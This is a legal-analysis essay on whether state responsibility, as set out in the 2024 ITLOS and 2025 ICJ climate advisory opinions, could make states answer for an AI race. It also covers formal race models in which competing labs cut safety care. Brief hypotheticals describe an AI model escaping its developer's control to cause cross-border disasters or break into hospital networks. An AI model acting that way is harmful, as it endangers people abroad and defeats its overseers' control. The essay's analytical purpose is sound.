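# Shared State Responsibility in the 2024 and 2025 Climate Advisory Opinions, and Whether It Could Apply to an AI Race

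## What the two courts decided and how state responsibility works

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state must answer for breaking its obligations and what it then owes. The textbook case involves one state that does wrong and one that is harmed, but many real dangers involve more. If firms in several states together create a grave danger, must each of those states answer for it, and for how much? Two international courts have recently addressed parts of that question for climate change. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg created by a 1982 treaty on the oceans, set out what states must do about greenhouse gases that harm the sea. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, addressed states' climate obligations more broadly, along with the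 legal consequences of breaching them. Both courts gave advisory opinions, which answer a legal question from an authorised body and do not bind states. Neither court ruled on artificial intelligence, so applying their reasoning to it is an inference.

An AI race is a competition among firms and states to build the most capable AI first, and the pressure to win can make them less careful about safety. As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with freely downloadable weights come from Chinese firms and are some months behind. A legal adviser would therefore look first at the United States and China. Other governments, such as those of Britain and France, have a smaller part, because Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London and the developer Mistral is French.

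### How each opinion came about

Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu founded the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law in October 2021. Its main function is to ask ITLOS for advisory opinions. On 12 December 2022, it asked what specific obligations the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have to prevent marine pollution linked to climate change and to protect the marine environment from the effects of climate change. Some states objected that the convention does not expressly let the full Tribunal give advisory opinions. The large emitters, whose duties were at stake, had also never joined the Commission. The Tribunal replied that the convention gives it jurisdiction over "matters" for which another agreement provides, and that the Commission's founding treaty was such an agreement. It announced its answer on 21 May 2024 in a press release, *Tribunal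 Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*.

The Tribunal first found that greenhouse gas emissions meet the convention's definition of marine pollution, because they put a substance (carbon dioxide) and a form of energy (heat) into the sea, with harmful effects. The convention's existing duties on pollution therefore applied. ASIL's *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, a short review from the American Society of International Law, lists articles 192, 194, 207, 212, 213 and 222 among their sources. The Tribunal read many of these duties as requiring states to do their utmost but not to guarantee success, and it called the standard of effort "stringent" because the harm could be serious and irreversible. It also held that a state does not meet these duties simply by complying with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty under which each state sets its own targets.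 The Tribunal left largely open what a stringent standard requires of a particular government in a particular year.

The ICJ opinion began in 2019, when twenty-seven law students at the University of the South Pacific wrote to the region's governments, urging them to take climate change to the Court. Vanuatu took up the idea and built a coalition. On 29 March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/276 without a vote and with 132 co-sponsors, putting two questions to the Court. The first was what obligations states have to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, and the second was what legal consequences follow for states whose acts and omissions have significantly harmed that system. Ninety-nine states took part, in writing or at the December 2024 hearings. On 23 July 2025 all fourteen judges who sat agreed on the answer, which the Secretary-General passed to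 the Assembly in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Fewer than one in five of the Court's advisory opinions are unanimous, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*.

The two opinions differ mostly because of the second question. ITLOS interpreted one convention and addressed only states' duties. The ICJ drew on the climate treaties, other environmental treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law and customary international law, and then set out the consequences of a breach. Customary law consists of rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It matters more for AI than the climate treaties do, because those treaties bind only the states that join them and concern only the climate.

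The ICJ also limited its answer. It declined to say whether any particular state or group of states had broken the law, because that requires assessing the facts case by case. It read the second question as covering only wrongful conduct and did not address injuries from acts that international law permits, so a state harmed by another's lawful conduct cannot rely on this opinion.

### From duty to remedy

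In answering the second question, the Court relied on the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. These articles, known as the ILC Articles, are not a treaty, but the Court relies on them because they reflect customary international law in many respects. Their central concept is the internationally wrongful act, which is an act or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. An adviser can use this concept and the Court's treatment of damage to ask six questions in order.

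1. Duty: did the state have an obligation that covers this danger?
2. Breach: did it take less care than the obligation demands?
3. Attribution: was the failure the state's own?
4. Causation: did the failure cause the damage?
5. Division: if several states failed, how much falls on each?
6. Remedy: what must the state now do or pay?

The ILC Articles address attribution before breach, but when private firms do the dangerous work, it is easier to ask first what the state should have done.

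Suppose a private dye maker in one state empties its waste into a river that flows into a second state, and the fish there die. Customary international law clearly requires the upstream state to use all means at its disposal to prevent activities within its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the environment.

The dead fish do not by themselves prove a breach. The standard is due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent harm from activities under its jurisdiction or control. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the Court explains that a state does not incur responsibility merely because it missed the desired result, but does if it failed to take all measures within its power. An upstream government that set strict limits, inspected the plant and fined the owner may have met this standard even if a valve bursts. A government that issued a licence but never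 sent an inspector probably has not.

States have a duty to regulate private actors, and the Court treated a state's failure to do so as the state's own wrongful act. This removes most of the difficulty of attribution, because the company's conduct does not have to count as the state's. In the river case, the omission is the licensing ministry's, and a ministry's omissions are attributable to the state. Climate scientists use "attribution" to mean tracing an effect to its causes, and the Court distinguished the two meanings.

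A state can be responsible without having caused any damage, but an injured state that wants reparation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, in the Court's words. If the waste came from one factory, chemists can match the dye in the fish to the dye at the outfall and show how the waste killed the fish. Lawyers still have to show that proper inspection would have kept the waste out of the river, but they don't have to divide the compensation because nobody else is involved.

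The upstream state must end the breach if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not happen again. It must also make full reparation by restoring the river or, where that is not possible, paying compensation, perhaps with a formal apology. The first two obligations do not depend on harm, so the downstream state could in principle demand proper inspections before any fish died, provided the failure to inspect was already a breach. This may be the most useful feature of the rules for a technology whose worst effects lie in the future, though the Court did not have such a case in mind.

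If a hundred states along the river each have a factory, attribution hardly changes, since each state still answers for its own laws and inspectors. Breach is also still judged separately for each state. A government that regulated its factory well has done nothing wrong, even if the factory adds some waste to the water, so there may be far fewer than a hundred wrongdoers.

With several polluting states, a breach of duty is harder to show, because each discharge may be harmless alone and each government can say that nothing significant left its own pipe. Causation is harder still, because the fish die of the mixture, and it is much easier to prove that pollution killed them than to prove whose pollution it was. In the climate setting, the Court conceded that the causal link is more tenuous than with local sources of pollution, but denied that this makes proof impossible. Responsibility must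 also be divided among the states, which was unnecessary with a single polluter. The Court held that an injured state may pursue each wrongdoing state separately, and left the shares to later cases. The remedy is also less effective, because the fish will still die if only one state stops polluting.

Climate change resembles the example of the river with a hundred factories, because nearly every state contributes, in very unequal amounts, and their combined emissions cause the damage. An AI race has far fewer entrants, perhaps two that matter most, which should make the responsible governments easier to identify. The other steps would not be easier, because the entrants also respond to one another, and a court would have to decide how to treat a danger that arises from those responses.

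### What an advisory opinion is worth

The General Assembly may put any legal question to the ICJ under article 96 of the UN Charter, and the Court may answer under article 65 of its Statute. The answer is not binding, unlike a judgment between two states that have agreed to let the Court decide their dispute. But when one participant worried that the Court would be making law, the Court repeated an older formula, that it "states the existing law and does not legislate". If its account of the law is correct, the underlying rules bound states before the opinion and still bind them. The main dispute is over whether the account is correct, and governments' reactions matter to that question. States could in principle reject the Court's reading, as Northeastern University School of Law points out, and when they affirm it they signal that they accept it as an accurate statement of the law.

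On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), a resolution that Vanuatu and a group of other states had put forward and dozens of governments had co-sponsored, after eleven rounds of consultations. In it the Assembly welcomes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". It calls on all states to comply with their obligations as the Court identified them, and names the duties to prevent significant harm with due diligence and to co-operate in good faith. It repeats the consequences of breach, including the Court's causation condition for reparation. It also asks the Secretary-General to report, in the session that opens in September 2027, on ways to advance compliance, "without implying any determination of responsibility", and puts the subject on its agenda for the following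 session.

The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. It also reports that the Assembly rejected four amendments before the vote. But according to the automatic record in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), Saudi Arabia and Kuwait withdrew two of them in a dispute over procedure, and IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* also reports only two rejections.

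A majority of that size is strong evidence of what most governments are willing to say the law is, but weaker evidence of what they will do. At the previous climate conference, in Belém, some states treated any reference to the opinion as a "red line", according to *Cooperation Is Not a Choice*, an explainer by the American climate policy group C2ES. Lawyers expect the main effect to come through litigation. Rick Saines, an American lawyer interviewed in Kouchakji's *Climate crisis* (2026), thinks claimants will cite the vote to argue that the Court's position is becoming settled law. He also expects courts to find it harder to dismiss their cases early.

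For an AI race, the split between the two leading host states is more informative than the vote total. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that China, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates voted in favour, while India abstained. China had co-sponsored an amendment on finance for developing countries but still voted for the resolution. Its vote endorsed duties about the climate and the environment, and inferring a position on AI from it would need a further argument.

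The United States objected to the substance as well as the procedure. Its representative, in the UN Transcripts record, rejected as legally wrong the view that states must prevent significant harm to the global climate as a whole, and said such a rule would interfere with each state's sovereign right to manage its energy policy. She also disagreed with the Court on the duty to co-operate. Saudi Arabia argued that climate obligations belong within the climate treaties alone. The American objection is the more serious one for the AI question. In that speech the United States disputed extending the older rule, about harm that crosses from one state into another, to a global system that all states share. It did not dispute the older rule itself. Someone who wanted to use the rule against an AI race would have to extend it even further, and apply it to the government that hosts the leading firms.

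## Finding a legal duty that covers AI development

A government's carelessness in letting an AI firm neglect safety does not by itself breach international law. Due diligence is a standard of effort, so a court must identify what the state had a duty to prevent before it can ask whether the state tried hard enough. If no duty covers AI development, questions of breach, causation and compensation do not arise.

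The *Alabama* arbitration is an early example of how a legal duty and the standard of due diligence fit together. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the United States complained that Britain had failed to stop them. The two governments agreed on rules for an arbitration in the 1871 Treaty of Washington, and in 1872 the arbitrators recognised that Britain owed due diligence in performing its obligations as a neutral. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) cites the case in its history of the concept. Ridings leads the International Law Commission's current work on the subject. The shipbuilders were private firms, as AI developers are, but Britain already had a duty under the law of neutrality. Governments whose firms train powerful models have no equally specific rule.

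A claimant could look for the missing duty in four places: a general rule about harmful uses of a state's territory, the duty to prevent environmental harm, human rights law, and a new treaty or customary rule.

### How the duty to prevent developed

A private company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal limited this to cases "of serious consequence" with clear and convincing evidence of injury. It held Canada responsible for the company's pollution, but the rule it stated covered only injury by fumes.

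Eight years later, the ICJ stated a much broader duty in the Corfu Channel case, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships, because no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This duty is not limited to environmental harm.

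The Court later applied this duty to the environment. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it recognised that states must ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, it said that a state must use all available means to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

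The 2025 climate opinion cites all four decisions in paragraph 272 and applies the duty to the climate system in paragraph 273 of the text that the UN General Assembly circulated. Relying on its 1996 wording about areas beyond national control, the Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm and not a cumulative, global process. It called the climate system "an integral and vitally important part of the environment" and held that the duty arises only when there is a risk of significant harm to the environment.

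The Court took a broad view of where the harm may occur and how it may arise, but it still described the duty as protecting the environment. Someone who wants to use the duty against an AI race usually needs it to protect other things too, such as lives, computer networks or a society's control over its own affairs. The best hint that the duty might extend to these is that the Court cited Corfu Channel, a case about ships and sailors, as part of the duty's origins.

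### A general duty about the use of territory

If the environmental duty grew out of Corfu Channel, it may be one application of a wider rule that still exists. Ridings's 2024 syllabus for the Commission, published by the United Nations, gives this view some historical support by tracing due diligence to nineteenth-century practice on neutrality and the protection of foreigners, long before courts applied it to pollution. But in her 2026 Cambridge lecture, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings pointed out that the ICJ did not expressly say whether a broader obligation covers other kinds of harm. She left open whether the Court had allowed for a general duty or had confined due diligence to a standard that accompanies other duties.

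*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, derives two conditions from the Corfu Channel judgment. The state must know that something on its territory could harm another state's rights, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm. Some AI cases would meet both conditions. Suppose a firm's AI agent is breaking into hospital networks abroad, and the host government knows this and could order the firm to switch it off. That government would be in much the same position as Albania was in Corfu Channel.

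An AI race is harder to fit, because most of the conduct that makes it dangerous happens before anyone abroad is harmed. When a firm shortens its safety tests, or trains a model that it may not be able to control, it is unclear which right of another state it has infringed. Ridings lists this among the unresolved problems: if there is a duty not to harm other states' rights, the rights that trigger it have to be specified. A state's interest in having careful neighbours is probably not enough. A claimant could reply that Albania had a duty to warn before the ships hit the mines, but in that case the mines were already in the water and the ships were approaching.

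The other difficulty is showing that the state knew of the danger. UNIDIR notes that the Court did not infer Albania's knowledge merely from the presence of the mines on its territory. A government might know that frontier models are dangerous in general without knowing of a particular threat. But UNIDIR also describes the knowledge requirement as being aware of a risk or anticipating it, so a claimant has some room to argue that a state is also responsible for what it should have known.

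#### What states have said about cyberspace

Governments have argued most about whether a general duty exists in the context of cyberspace, and the results are discouraging for a claimant. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm under which no state should knowingly let anyone use its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts through computers and networks. A successor group explained in 2021 that a state that is aware of such an act, or has been notified of it in good faith, should take appropriate and feasible steps to stop it, but has no duty to monitor everything that happens on its networks. Even a binding version of this norm would leave out much of an AI race, because training a model is not in itself an internationally wrongful act.

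Some states think due diligence is already a binding duty. The Netherlands called it an obligation in its own right in 2019. The United States disagreed in a 2021 UN collection of national positions, saying it had not found the state practice and legal conviction that would support a general obligation. Britain said the same year that states had called the norm non-binding, so there was not yet enough practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. The dispute continued in a five-year UN negotiation, where the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others complained that a draft text did not adequately reflect the discussions on due diligence, according to Digital Watch.

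A customary rule can form without every state's agreement, so American opposition alone would not prevent one. But under a widely accepted doctrine, a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it. The claimant could then establish a general duty that does not bind the United States, which has the most advanced AI firms.

#### What the International Law Commission has said

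The Commission may eventually clarify the matter, but it hasn't yet. Ridings's first report, dated March 2026, surveys more than a century of material and identifies questions for later study, according to the summary in the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law*. According to UNIDIR, the report also acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes to look for elements common to different fields. Because this is a plan for finding out whether general rules exist, a claimant could not cite it as a finding that they do.

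The Commission debated the report between 30 June and 7 July 2026 (International Law Commission, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, 2026). In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* (2026), one of its 34 members suggested an arrangement that would help someone looking for a general duty. The no-harm rule, under which a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control, would be the broad foundation. The duty to prevent would be its environmental version, and due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with that duty. Oyarzábal noted that several states had argued in the climate proceedings for an even wider concept that extends beyond environmental harm.

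But most of the detailed practice comes from environmental and climate law, and Oyarzábal warned that carrying it over to general international law might distort it. He agreed with Ridings that it was too early to say categorically whether due diligence is an obligation of its own, and he accepted that the Commission might find no general rule. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, had already set out to see whether different fields share an understanding of due diligence. According to Oyarzábal, their group at the International Law Association, a private body, stopped work because it lacked a workable method for comparing the fields.

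### The environmental duty

The ICJ has already stated this duty, so the claimant does not have to prove that it exists. The Court held that the duty can arise before any harm occurs, if there is a risk of significant harm. It also held that a court should weigh the probability of harm together with its severity, so a small chance of an enormous disaster could be enough to trigger the duty.

The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility, take a similar approach. They define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. Article 3, which UNIDIR quotes, requires the state where the activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles are not a treaty, but in one respect they are more useful to an AI claimant than the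 ICJ's formula, because they cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment.

However, the articles have important limits for AI. They apply only to harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, which excludes the high seas, and only to harm caused by the physical consequences of an activity. The Commission added the second condition to exclude damage from monetary, social and economic policies, so a financial crash or mass unemployment caused by AI would almost certainly fall outside the articles.

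The Commission's commentary explains the physical condition using the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will explode, because that risk comes from the materials themselves, but not the risk that somebody will later use the weapons in a war. By analogy, they would probably not cover a model that terrorists use to design a pathogen. A model that escapes its developer's control and wrecks a chemical plant abroad is closer to the exploding stockpile. But the danger comes from what the software does, not from any physical property of the computers running it, so a court could reasonably decide that case either way.

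The ICJ's own formula does not contain this physical condition, but it does require a risk to the environment. Its clearest application to AI is to the emissions from generating electricity for data centres, which fall within the climate opinion. This is also the least helpful application, because a claimant could win on emissions without addressing the danger of a race, which would be just as great if every data centre ran on solar power.

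A claimant might instead argue that any serious threat to human health is environmental harm, but the ICJ is unlikely to have meant that. In 1996 the Court equated the environment with people's living space, quality of life and health, including those of generations not yet born, and it repeated the passage in 2025. A broad reading would count a catastrophe that killed millions of people as environmental harm even if it left the forests untouched. But the Court was explaining why the environment matters to people, and the same reading would make a conventional invasion an environmental matter too. The environmental duty is most useful where AI threatens ecological damage directly, for instance through an engineered crop disease or an attack on a nuclear plant.

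### Human rights and precaution

The most developed argument for a duty specific to AI comes from three law professors in Hong Kong. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in five steps that existing international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

1. AI poses some risk of human extinction. Nobody knows the probability, but it is not zero.
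2. Where an activity may cause grave and irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. This is the precautionary principle.
3. The principle is a general principle of international law, and it now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk to humanity.
4. The right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as to refrain from killing them.
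5. Read together with precaution, the right to life obliges states to regulate AI now, before anyone can prove how large the risk is.

For the first step, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also quote statements by officials, which may be more useful in court. In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A government that has said this will find it hard to argue later that it could not have foreseen the threat.

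The argument is weakest where it treats the precautionary principle as an obligation to act. The best-known statement of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". Taken literally, this allows governments to act before the evidence is complete and stops them from citing incomplete evidence as a reason to wait, but it does not clearly require action from a government that has no other duty to act. The principle also opens with the aim of protecting the environment, so extending it to every existential risk needs separate support. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours remain in dispute.

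The ICJ's opinion suggests that precaution can oblige a state to act, but only where the state already has a duty. The Court listed precaution, along with equity and sustainable development, among the guiding principles for interpreting and applying other rules, and did not use it to create a duty to prevent harm. It called precaution an "approach or principle", which avoided a long-running argument about its status. But the Court also agreed with an earlier ITLOS opinion on deep-sea mining that a state breaches due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". So a state with a duty to prevent harm may have to act on incomplete evidence.

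This weakens the third step more than the conclusion. Druzin and colleagues derive their duty from the right to life, so they could drop the claim that precaution is a general principle of law and instead use precaution as the Court did, to decide how much care an existing duty requires. That argument would be less ambitious but easier to defend, and it would depend on how far the right to life extends.

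The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and each party owes its obligations to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted this broadly in 2018. It said states must take reasonable measures to ensure that companies' activities on their territory respect the right to life of people abroad, if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The Committee's views are not binding, and both "direct" and "foreseeable" would be contested in an AI case. Oyarzábal observes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses in this way, but asks how such a duty fits into the law of state responsibility. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted jurisdiction more narrowly. In 2024 it rejected a climate case that young people in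 Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction, and this precedent would matter for claims against Britain or France.

A claim about human extinction can partly avoid the problem of borders, because the host state's own population is also under threat. A government that failed to protect its own people from a lethal AI system would be in breach even if it owed nothing to foreigners. Another state would still have to show that it has standing to bring a claim on their behalf. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so a claim against China would have to rely on customary human rights law, which the ICJ also treated as applicable. It would be hard to prove that the customary right to life includes a duty to regulate uncertain technological risks.

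### A new treaty or customary rule

A treaty on AI could make all these analogies unnecessary. The parties could define which models it covers, require particular tests before training or release, and say who inspects the results. A claimant could then argue about compliance with a written rule, without having to show that AI is comparable to cross-border air pollution.

The states whose firms lead the AI race have the most to lose by joining a new treaty, and they could stay out. A new treaty also would not normally make earlier conduct unlawful. One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which aims to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address existential risk, and its drafters deliberately kept its principles general.

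The ICJ's climate opinion offers only limited help in getting a treaty on AI. The Court said that states do not have to conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts to reach appropriate forms of collective action. It derived that duty for the protection of the environment, but it also traced co-operation to the UN Charter, whose purposes include solving economic, social and humanitarian problems together. A claimant can therefore argue that states must at least negotiate about AI, though a duty to negotiate would not by itself require them to impose particular safety rules on firms.

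The Court also rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties displaced stronger general rules. A special treaty displaces other rules only if the two conflict or if the parties show an intention to exclude the other rules, and the Court found neither. States negotiating about AI could therefore accept a modest first treaty without giving up existing duties, provided they do not include a clause that makes it exclusive.

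International declarations on AI safety may contribute to a new customary rule, but the British argument about cyberspace shows that they can also be used as evidence against one. If governments keep describing their commitments as voluntary, a court may conclude that no binding rule exists.

### What a claimant must show

A claimant may rely on more than one duty in the same case. Where AI threatens serious ecological damage, the environmental duty should come first, because the claimant can concentrate on the facts instead of proving that the rule exists. Where the threat is mainly to human life, the right to life is a better basis than a general territorial duty, which the United States has expressly doubted. The general duty is most plausible when a government knows about a specific harmful operation and lets it continue. A new treaty would help future cases most, but a claimant cannot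 sue on one until the host states accept it.

| Source of the duty | What the claimant must show | Sign that the argument has failed |
|---|---|---|
| General duty about territory | The rule exists outside environmental law and binds the host state; the conduct infringes an identifiable right; the government knew, or arguably should have known, and could have acted | The court treats due diligence only as a standard that accompanies other duties, or the claimant can name an interest in safety but no right |
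| Environmental duty | AI development creates a risk of significant environmental harm, by a route that the claimant can describe | The complaint would stay essentially the same if the claimant deleted the ecological damage |
| Right to life with precaution | The host state owes the duty to the people at risk; the threat is reasonably foreseeable; the duty requires regulation despite uncertainty | The court places the victims outside the state's jurisdiction, or holds that precaution permits regulation but does not require it |
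| New treaty or customary rule | The host state has joined a treaty that covers the dangerous conduct, or general practice and legal conviction support a customary rule | The leading host states stay outside the treaty, or governments keep calling their commitments voluntary |

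## Showing that the danger comes from many states together

Once a claimant has found a duty that covers AI development, the host governments will probably reply that none of them created the danger alone. The ICJ rejected a similar argument about climate change and explained why in paragraphs 274 to 279 of its opinion.

### What the courts said about cumulative harm

In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice found that a risk of harm is enough to trigger the duty to prevent it. The court added details that help a claimant in a case about AI. States must consider the long-term risks of today's activities. If some harm has already happened, the duty continues as long as more could follow. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care a state must take.

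In paragraph 276, the Court held that a risk of significant harm may exist where the harm comes from the cumulative effect of acts by various states and by private actors under their jurisdiction or control, even if it is difficult to identify "a specific share of responsibility" for any one state. States must also assess the possible cumulative effects of what they and their firms do. The Court was deciding only whether the duty to prevent harm applies, so a claimant cannot rely on this passage to collect compensation without showing states' shares of responsibility.

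In the next paragraph the Court applied the idea to the climate, where the risk comes from the sum of all emissions over time and not from any particular power station or factory. A state still cannot escape the duty by pointing out that its own emissions are insignificant in isolation. In paragraph 279 the Court concluded that the duty arises from a general risk to which states contribute "in markedly different ways".

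The idea that minor acts count comes from paragraph 365 of the ITLOS opinion (2024), which is narrower than the ICJ's use of it suggests. ITLOS was interpreting article 206 of the law of the sea convention, which requires states to assess planned activities, including private ones, that may seriously pollute the sea. It held that the article's broad wording "does not preclude" an assessment from covering cumulative impacts. The ICJ quoted that paragraph a year later but went further, holding that states must assess cumulative impacts. The ICJ is therefore the better citation for the obligation, and ITLOS for the reasoning behind it.

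### Four ways an AI disaster could involve several states

Neither court considered AI, and whether their words fit an AI race depends on how the harm would come about.

The simplest case is additive harm, in which many small harms add up. Suppose criminals use AI models from six countries to hack into sewage works around a shared sea. Each country's models account for only a few attacks a year, but the untreated sewage released by all the attacks together kills the fisheries. Paragraph 276 describes this kind of harm almost exactly.

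Threshold harm appears only when the total passes a certain level. Suppose the engineers who maintain the software in chemical plants can repair twenty serious flaws a month, and models from each of three countries let attackers find ten. The engineers could repair every flaw found with the models of any two countries. With all three, ten more flaws go unrepaired each month, and eventually attackers cause toxic leaks. The ITLOS passage covers this case well, because each country's contribution is harmless alone but significant in interaction with the others. Threshold harm is harder to prove than additive harm, because the claimant must show roughly where the threshold lies, and every government will say that its ten flaws were among the twenty that the engineers could have repaired.

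A single developer's system might also cause the whole disaster, for example if a model escapes one firm's control and releases an engineered crop disease. The cumulative passages do not describe this single-source harm. But nobody knows in advance which firm it will be. If four developers in two countries each run an independent 2 percent risk of such a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 7.8 percent. A claimant could call this a general risk to which both states contribute, in the words of paragraph 279. The comparison with climate change is imperfect, because every state's emissions end up in the atmosphere, while three of the four developers may add nothing to the eventual disaster. The claimant may not need the comparison, because a 2 percent chance of an enormous disaster is probably a significant risk on its own. Each host state would then have a duty under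 the ordinary test in paragraph 275.

People who worry about an AI race usually have competitive harm in mind. Suppose a firm learns that a foreign rival will launch a new model in the spring, and cuts its safety testing from six months to two. The rival hears of this and cuts its testing as well. One of the models then causes a disaster. Only one firm built the model that did the damage, but its competitor's speed helped to make that firm careless.

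The courts probably haven't covered competitive harm, although the word "interaction" in paragraph 365 could be read to include it. Greenhouse gases accumulate physically in the air and the sea, whereas a race works through rivals' decisions, so a court that accepted competitive harm would be extending the reasoning from physical effects to influence on behaviour. The best support for that extension is the Court's statement that states need to avert a combined risk through a co-ordinated and co-operative response, since a race is hard to stop in any other way.

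A claimant can reduce this difficulty by arguing first that each state's own firms create a significant risk, and using the race as evidence that the risk is serious and foreseeable. That argument would survive even if the court rejected the claim of competitive harm. The cumulative argument would fail if the court found that each firm made its safety decisions independently of what firms abroad were doing.

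### How a race can lower the care that firms take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of care *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking less care. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

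A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Take the version in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams reduces its care by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. That happens one time in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

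*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams take full care. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each team takes half of the possible care, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full care and the danger disappears.

The surprising result is about information. The table shows what the model's formulas give for teams with full enmity, in a race where capability matters more than in the last example (*μ* = 2).

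| What each team knows | Probability of disaster, two teams | Probability of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and sees a rival close behind. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

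The model also creates a problem for a claim against several states. When all capabilities are public, how careful the leader is depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. Since the three leading developers are all American, the rival that worries each of them most may be another American firm. If so, the race is largely domestic, and the United States alone would be responsible for it.

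The claimant could reply that a government fears losing to a foreign power much more than a firm fears losing to a neighbour. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest varying it as a refinement. Evidence that officials relaxed safety rules because of competition from China would help show that the pressure came from abroad. If only domestic rivals appear in the records, the claim against several states may well fail.

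#### Extensions and criticism

Later models changed the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and careful developers have higher costs and move more slowly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the original model to include a pledge by firms to share exceptionally large profits, which would leave the losers better off.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the danger comes from speed. Each lab keeps its safety effort fixed and chooses how much computing power to put into making its models more capable. Safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower lab can know more about controlling its models by the time they become dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab considers only its own losses when it decides how fast to go.

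Gan's example covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, not an estimate. If it were below about 12 percent, the model could not explain why the labs race at the assumed speed.

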